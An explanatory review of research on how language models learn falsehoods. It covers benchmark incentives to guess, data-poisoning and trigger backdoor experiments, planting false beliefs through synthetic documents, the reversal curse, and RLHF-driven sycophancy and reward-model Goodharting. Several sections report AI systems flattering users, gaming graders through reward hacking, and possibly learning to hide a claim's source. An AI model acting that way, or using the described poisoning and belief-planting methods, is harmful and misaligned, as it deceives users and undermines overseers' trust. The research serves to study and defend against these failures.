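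Some falsehoods have little to do with missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to the model rather than the data. Their theorems assume clean training text, and the researchers expect error rates to be higher with real text, which contains errors and half-truths.

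### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues also have an explanation for why falsehoods survive post-training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing.

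Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. The instructions would state a confidence target t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so it pays to answer only when more than 90% sure.

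The scoring rule can determine whether guessing raises or lowers a model's score. On a Google benchmark of factual accuracy, GPT-5 declined to answer 13% of the questions and got 64.3% of the rest right, for an overall accuracy of 55.7%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. If it had guessed on the questions it declined and got a fifth of them right, its accuracy would have risen to about 58%. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, the same guesses would have lowered its score from about 25 points per 100 questions to 17.

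The calculation shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. On the same benchmark, Claude 4 Sonnet declined to answer 45% of the questions that relied on its stored knowledge. Developers who face much the same public tests have evidently made different choices about guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several post-training methods reduce hallucinations, even though most benchmarks reward hallucinating.

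Better scoring would also do little about imitative falsehoods, because confidence targets help when a model is uncertain, and a consistent error in the data can make it too confident. A penalty for wrong answers discourages a model from guessing a birthday because the model spreads its probability over hundreds of dates. But if nearly every page in its training data repeats the same myth, the model may give that myth a probability of 95% and state it under any of these rules.

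### When sources disagree

The most probable answer can be right even if most pages are wrong, as with the randomly labelled digits, provided the errors are spread over many alternatives. But if 60% of the pages that mention a battle copied the same wrong date from one faulty encyclopedia, the most probable answer is wrong.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

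| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, only the largest of these models favoured the truth. The low figures for the smaller ones partly reflect how little they had learned, since they also gave probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. With a consistent false rule, no model favoured the truth. (The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions tended to be shorter, which makes them more probable.)

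The models look much better when the correct solution is compared with just the one wrong solution in the data. On this measure, which also adjusts for length, the largest model preferred the correct solution for 87.4% of problems. Krestnikov considers this misleading as evidence of a preference for truth, because the probability of error is divided among many wrong solutions, so each one is unlikely. But that division helps a user who sees only the most probable answer.

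It is less clear why the largest model favoured the truth. Krestnikov proposed that a set of true answers is easier to compress than a set of random errors, but withdrew this explanation after two experiments failed to support it. Consistency doesn't explain every case either, since models still favoured the truth over one consistent false rule that altered only the first step of a calculation. The models were small and worked mostly on mathematics, so the results are a guide to what the training objective does by itself rather than to how a large model handles conflicting news reports.

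Large models can also use cues about a claim's source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. The conflicting texts were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that models weigh training documents the same way.

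Post-training can then change which of the competing answers a model gives. Kalai and colleagues report that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These are relatively easy to correct because the right answer is usually in the pretraining text and developers know which myths to look for. An obscure error that no developer or rater notices is likely to remain. Adding facts at this stage is also not always reliable. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucinations at first and later increased them.

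### How little false text can matter

The learners described in earlier sections tolerated random errors in a large share of their data, but deliberately consistent errors can have an effect in far smaller amounts. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that, for vaccines, about 2,000 false articles, making up one million of 100 billion tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

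That is a modest increase, and the corrupted models still did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical language models. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of harmful content by checking the models' output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between medical concepts. Judging from their combined accuracy score, about one in five of the alarms was false.

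In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker does not need more false text to create a backdoor as training sets grow, although a proportion such as 0.001% suggests the opposite. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, here producing gibberish, that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

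The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

A likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Every training example that does contain it still pairs it with gibberish, no matter how much clean text a developer adds. This is an extreme form of the problem Angluin and Laird described, in which errors are rare overall but dominate one recognisable kind of example.

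Unlike a backdoor, a false claim about vaccines competes with many pages that contradict it. The result for backdoors therefore doesn't show that 250 articles could change what a model says about a well-covered subject. They might for a subject that hardly anyone else has written about, but Souly and colleagues did not test false claims. The next section discusses whether a model that repeats a planted claim also believes it.

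It is also unclear how long such a backdoor would last. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic post-training, and they say earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it is inconclusive. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, malicious instructions hidden in the documents a model retrieves are often a more pressing risk for medical tools already in use.

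## Can a model misread the text it learns from?

A current language model can usually explain a passage in its prompt, including a warning that the passage is false. But if developers train the model on that passage, it may learn the false claim and disregard the warning. It may also learn that A is B without learning that B is A. Even if a model understands people's values, it may not act on them.

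### Planting a false claim

Developers can test what a model learns from text by writing the text themselves. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate thousands of documents that support a false claim, fine-tune a model on them and check whether it treats the claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 claims and counts a claim as deeply believed if the model treats it like a fact from ordinary pretraining.

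For each claim, a language model first described a world in which the claim was true, with background and consequences. It then wrote roughly 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, averaging 500 tokens each. Slocum and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary web pages, because models trained on the synthetic documents alone kept mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture.

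The claims had four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Recent event | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the model's training data |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV league in 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
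| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

One test of belief was whether the model used a claim without being reminded of it. A model fine-tuned on the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models used most of the planted claims in these tasks, but used egregiously false ones less consistently.

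Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the belief survived a challenge. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Most beliefs held up, again except for some egregious ones. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Additional reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, abandoned the belief partway through in at most about 10% of cases.

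The last test used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes, on a smaller model, specifically to detect planted falsehoods. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed all those about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, though, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up on that.

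Other ways of planting a claim had weaker effects. A persuasive prompt could make the model act on a claim, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the parameters that store a particular fact mostly failed to produce a coherent belief.

Models typically came to believe a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and more documents helped with egregious claims. That is many more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, probably because most of these claims had to displace something the model already knew. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well whether training would make the model believe it. Since the documents made up half of a short, final round of training, we can't infer from these figures how many false web pages would have the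 same effect in pretraining.

### Warnings and sources

Schuster and colleagues found that models tend to favour credible sources when the prompt contains conflicting texts. To see whether credibility also matters in training, Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. The strength of the resulting belief hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened it on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic. Belief depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

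Warnings had little effect too. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and that its purpose was to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts, and another called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief in egregious claims but made little or no difference to belief in other claims. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised the notices and concluded that the contents were false.

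The training procedure may explain this. If a 25-token warning precedes a 500-token document, about 95% of the model's predictions are of the document's tokens, and the loss falls when the model makes those tokens more probable. The model can do this by learning that such words follow such warnings, or by making the claim more probable in every context. The training data does little to favor the first option, because it contains few if any examples of what to say about cake temperatures when there is no warning.

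One kind of label did work when Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with chats. Each chat opened with an instruction that described the false world and told the model to pretend it was real. When prompted without that instruction, the trained model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that training changed the model's role-play but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents reduced belief but did not prevent it.

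*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a model should believe a claim only while it is in the prompt. The original Qwen3-8B often answered in line with a false claim placed there, but it nearly always mentioned the claim's source. On simple questions, it acted on the claim without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned it on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in a marked slot before each document. On claims absent from this training, the rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. These beliefs were less stable than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, and the model gave them up more readily when a user objected.

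The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is also relevant to warnings. At the lowest of three rates, the model asserted the claims from its training only when they were in the prompt. At the two higher rates, it also asserted them when they were not in the prompt. Whether a model learns "this is true when the prompt states it" or simply "this is true" can thus depend on a setting unrelated to the meaning of the text.

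Warnings that a document is false are a form of negation, which earlier language models handled badly even within a sentence. Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that some older, specialised systems deleted "not" along with common words such as "the". The article argued that models learn meaning from associations between words, such as "rose" with "flower", but it was too pessimistic in claiming that nobody could learn "not" this way, since Llama 3.3 easily understood the notices when asked about them. The main difficulty now is what the model learns from a negated text during training.

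Articles debunking myths usually explain what is true, which gives a model something else to learn. The documents in these experiments supported the false claim from beginning to end, so the results don't show that debunking articles teach models the myths.

### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to learn what a true sentence implies. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some people and the description for others. Each group had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. Berglund and colleagues then tested the model with new questions that gave either the name or the description and asked for the other.

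| Order in training | Correct answers, same order | Correct answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given the film, the model was no more likely to name its director than to name a random person from the dataset. But models can easily reverse a sentence of this kind when it is in the prompt.

This happens because the model is trained to predict each word from the words before it. A sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" trains the model to give the film's title a high probability after her name, but not to produce her name after the title. A model that can't produce her name from the title therefore has just as low a loss on that sentence.

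GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son. Part of the gap might come from training GPT-4 to protect private information, but Llama models without such training had the same weakness. Berglund and colleagues treat the GPT-4 result as tentative because they couldn't inspect its training data.

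The reversal curse persists in models trained in the ordinary way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found reverse accuracy near 0% for Gemma-3 4B, even though its training included many other facts in both orders. They improved the result by placing a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence. The model could then use a film's title to predict its director's name. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When the hidden words never included the name, accuracy stayed at 0%.

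The improved models seem to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activity for each fact with that for its reverse and found that the two were far apart. No simple transformation distinguished a reversed fact from an unrelated one, although a more complicated link between a fact and its reverse is possible.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the curse to word order. The models it tested had learned inverse relations, and they were almost equally accurate in both directions when the training data included both. Well-known facts probably appear on the web in both orders, so users should encounter the problem mainly with obscure ones. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that some facts remain rare even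 in trillions of tokens. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Models that fill in hidden words in any order are also less affected, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines why.

Another remedy relies on the model understanding text better in its prompt than in its training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) puts the training text in a model's prompt, has the model draw inferences from it, and adds those inferences to the training data. Models trained this way generalised better.

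The reversal curse seems to conflict with the cake experiment, where a false baking temperature affected a model's estimate of maintenance costs. Slocum and colleagues also found that beliefs planted through English documents carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The variety of the documents probably explains much of the difference. When the training set contained only paraphrases of one description, the model answered direct questions about the claim just as well but applied it much less in other contexts. Varied documents present a claim in many settings and spell out some of its consequences, so their writer has already done part of the reasoning. By contrast, the 30 wordings in Berglund's experiment all kept the same order.

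### Ambiguous sentences

Reversing every sentence would also be a mistake. "Daphne Barrington is the director of the film" identifies one person, so it implies that the film's director is Daphne Barrington. "A husky is a dog" places one category inside another and doesn't imply that a dog is a husky. *A Theoretical Analysis* therefore counts a reversal as valid only if the original statement supports it. To draw the right inferences, a learner has to distinguish these two uses of "is".

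*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Alisa Liu et al., 2023) tested whether language models could spell out the possible readings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's answers, compared with 90% of the reference answers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result can't establish how well current models recognise ambiguity.

During training, a model can only predict the text it receives and cannot get clarification, as it could from a user in conversation. Training therefore corrects a wrong interpretation only if that interpretation leads to bad predictions. If every husky in a dataset is the only dog in its story, for instance, a model could treat "husky" and "dog" as synonyms and still predict the stories well.

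### From literal instructions to understood wishes

The oldest worry about ambiguity in AI is that a machine will do exactly what people say instead of what they mean. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener illustrated it with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an example with AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a system whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

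Richard Loosemore replied in a 2014 paper on the "Maverick Nanny", an imagined AI that makes people happy by force. He argued that a machine clever enough to carry out such a plan would also be clever enough to see that nobody had wanted it. Language models have strengthened this reply. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could already judge fairly reliably which outcomes people would want, though earlier writers had expected these to be very hard to specify for a machine.

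Rob Bensinger had already given the main reply in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. An AI's understanding of human wishes helps people only if its goals lead it to act on that understanding. A fraudster, for example, may know exactly what a victim wants and use that knowledge against them. Bostrom made the same point about the smiling machine, which might know that its programmers had meant something else.

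Barnett argued that a model that judges outcomes well gives developers a usable target for training other models, not that understanding guarantees good motives. This is an advance over writing down human values by hand, but it leaves open what a model learns when trained towards that target. If the judge makes consistent errors, as human raters do, the model may learn to produce what the judge rates highly instead of what people want.

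### Does alignment require language?

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that robust alignment between people and AI is impossible without linguistic communication. LaCroix treats alignment as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), as an employer does to an employee.

According to LaCroix, such problems arise from differences in information rather than from conflicting goals. Suppose the principal picks a number and both parties win a prize if the agent guesses it. They want the same thing, but the agent will usually fail unless told the number. Conversely, economic theory shows that a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent do what the principal wants. More complex tasks require the parties to exchange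 more information, and only language can convey goals with unlimited precision.

LaCroix adds that the goals of current AI systems are as rigid as the hand-written rules of early AI. Some researchers hope that machines will infer people's values from their behaviour, but many values could explain the same behaviour. Asking people what they want is faster and less ambiguous.

The number game convincingly shows that shared goals are not enough. The claim about contracts is weaker support, because a contract only controls an agent that responds to its rewards and penalties. A developer who knew everything about a badly motivated model would still need a way to change it. Developers have more power than most employers because they can retrain a model, but the retraining must produce the intended change. LaCroix accepts that language alone would not be enough for alignment.

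LaCroix also argues that language models offer little hope, since they learn the form of language without its meaning and people read meaning into their output. But LaCroix allows that a "functional" understanding could be enough for some problems. By that standard, current models already understand a good deal. They recognise a warning that a document is false and apply a claim about ovens to a budget. The experiments call into question whether training reliably conveys the information that a model could extract from the same words in a prompt.

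### What the experiments say about values

Because of that gap, the old fear of literalism extends to training documents. A model may understand an instruction in conversation and still learn the wrong thing from a training document with the same content. If developers train a model on stories about dishonest machines and label the stories as warnings, the labels may not determine what it learns. This is an extrapolation, because Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims and left values for future work.

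*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to testing values. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its grader to get a high score without doing the task properly. Learning to do this can make a model misbehave more broadly. The study fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, containing ten times as many tokens as Slocum's usual set. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. If a model's beliefs about an action determined what it learned from performing it, this training should have prevented the broader misbehaviour, but it didn't. The planted belief may have been too shallow, or beliefs of this kind may have little influence on later training, and one negative result can't distinguish between these explanations.

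None of these experiments settles whether a model that understands a value also cares about it. Good behaviour could come from a stable motive or from having learned what graders reward. Sutradhar and Roger faced a similar problem when they rewarded their model for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. They warn that this may have taught the model to hide the source of the claim without strengthening its belief. Probes for truth don't settle the question either, because a model that wants to help people and one that is indifferent to them could both represent "people do not want to be deceived" as true.

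## How do errors in human ratings distort a model's values?

Developers often teach a language model which answers are good by having people compare pairs of them. Random mistakes in these comparisons make people's preferences harder to learn but don't reverse them, whereas the model learns consistent mistakes, such as favoring flattery, as if they were what people want. Training the model to maximize a score based on the comparisons can enlarge both kinds of error. Comparisons alone can't show whether a rater who picks the flattering answer has made a mistake or simply likes flattery.

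### From comparisons to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952:

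P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model learns from the raters' choices with the usual logarithmic loss. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding five to every reward does not change the loss.

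Turning the formula round gives the gap that a set of choices implies:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If careful raters would choose A 90% of the time, the gap is ln 9, or 2.20. Now let them press the wrong button in 20% of comparisons. The records then show A winning

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the time, and the inferred gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. This is less than half the true gap, but A still has the higher reward, and it would at any flip rate below one half.

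| True preference for A | Recorded preference | True gap | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 99.9% | 79.9% | 6.91 | 1.38 |

Flipped ratings shrink strong preferences the most. If 20% of ratings are flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, so the inferred gap for a single pair can't exceed 1.39. The reward model may therefore learn that a disastrous answer is worse than a good one without learning how much worse.

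Developers can compensate for some of this by optimising harder. RLHF normally maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward), where β sets the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, the true gap of 2.20 would raise A to 90%, but the shrunken gap raises it only to 74%. Setting β to 2.1 brings A back to 90%.

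The same adjustment has the opposite effect on consistent errors. Suppose a user states a false belief, and one answer corrects it while another agrees. On accuracy alone, raters would favour the correction by 1, but they also give agreement a bonus of 1.5. The correction then wins only 38% of comparisons, and the agreeing answer gets a reward 0.5 higher. With β at 1, the agreeing answer rises from 50% to 62% of the model's output, and with β at 4 it rises to 88%.

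Raters can prefer agreement to correction in most comparisons without giving it a higher average reward, because Bradley–Terry rewards also reflect how lopsided each comparison is. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreement has a higher average reward only if the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) is positive, where P is the probability that raters prefer agreement in a given pairing. For example, agreement might win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairings and 1% of the time in the rest, where agreeing would be absurd. It then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of correction.

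### Evidence of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the evidence. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer lowered the assistants' accuracy by up to 27%. These models are long out of date, but the study also examined the human preference comparisons used to train such assistants.

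Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe them using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used these descriptions to predict which answers the raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

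Sharma and colleagues then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on both human and AI judgements. The model scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these rates apply to unusually polished falsehoods.

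In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after completing its release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

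Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting the fault, just as the husky classifier's validation labels were. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before this release and said it would add one.

Users also preferred sycophantic answers in a controlled experiment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality. They also judged themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 existing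 models on posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models' answers contradicted that judgment in 51% of cases.

### Do human ratings cause it?

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that much sycophancy is present before a model learns from comparisons. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their results averaged across the models. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the second how often it adopts the user's opinion, and the third how far its advice protects the user's self-image.

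| Sycophancy score (%) | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After training on comparisons | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Adopting opinions | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protecting self-image | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Fine-tuning on example answers made the models better at standing by correct answers but much more flattering in personal advice. Training on comparisons increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues also looked for datasets that activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were sets of example answers.

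This does not fully rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy. OpenAI notes that the example answers used in fine-tuning come from people or from existing models. If an existing model learned sycophancy from ratings, the next model can learn it from those answers before it is trained on any comparisons. The three open models also learned from fixed sets of comparisons, while OpenAI's faulty update used its users' reactions.

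Human comparisons contain a fairly weak preference for agreement with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's dataset, the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%. The difference was similar in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, but only 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

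There are important exceptions, however. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Appropriate agreement can also cause problems. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general, much as classifiers learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. *ELEPHANT* (2025), the source of the self-image test, also found that preference datasets implicitly reward sycophantic behaviour, which fits this picture of a real but limited bias.

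Optimisation increases sycophancy on some prompts and reduces it on others. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A model that is almost certain to correct the user changes little under moderate optimisation, because it produces few agreeing replies for training to reinforce.

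### Why a high score overstates quality

Random mistakes by raters can distort a model's values even after most of them have averaged out. Because the set of comparisons is finite, some error remains in the reward model. It stays there permanently, and because the reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, scoring an answer again doesn't reveal the error. Training then favours answers with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake.

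Let an answer's score be U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the error. Assume that V and X are independent and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since V and X then play identical roles in the sum, an answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 2. More generally,

expected quality = score × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X)

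so if the error varies twice as widely as the quality, with four times the variance, only a fifth of a high score is quality.

The table shows what happens when a system picks the highest-scoring of many answers.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average quality of the truly best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
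| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The error averages zero over all answers, but it averages 2.29 in the highest-scoring answer of 1,000. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The case is mild because quality continues to rise, though more slowly than the score.

Real reward models can do worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true performance began to fall once training had moved a model too far from its starting point. This can't happen if errors are independent and bell-shaped, so at least one of those two assumptions must have failed.

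### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. A rare glitch can serve as a simple stand-in for a heavy tail. In this example, the bell curves above still apply, but one answer in 10,000 contains a strange phrase that raises its score by 10. Without the glitch, about one answer in 130 million would score above 8, and its expected quality would be above 4. With the glitch, about one in 11,000 scores above 8, nearly always because of the phrase. The average quality of these answers is only 0.1, so a search for very high scores finds answers that are hardly better than a random one.

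If the glitch had a fixed size, searching for scores far above 10 would eventually favour quality again, but heavy-tailed errors keep getting larger as scores rise. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

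The usual penalty for moving away from the original model may not stop a model from exploiting errors in the ratings. RLHF measures that movement by the KL divergence, which is small if the model changes only a few of its outputs. Suppose that one in a million of the original model's answers has a mistaken reward of 10,000. A model that gives such an answer once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10 with a divergence of only 0.006 nats, even if the other 99.9% of its answers don't improve. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, however, loosening the penalty raises true quality, and does so without limit if quality has no upper bound.

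Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for text with an extreme reward. If a model produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the base model. Both reward models were small, and later ones may behave differently.

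The weaker part of the argument, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that error is independent of quality. Flattery can make an answer worse while increasing the error in its rating. When this happens, more optimisation may reduce quality even if no error is extreme.

### Yudkowsky's argument about predictable mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written pessimistically about AI risk, included rater error in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that people's errors are regular enough to predict, so the better a model learns to predict their ratings, the more exactly it reproduces their errors. A system that perfectly maximised those ratings would look for the cases where rater errors inflate them most, and Yudkowsky concludes that this would kill the raters.

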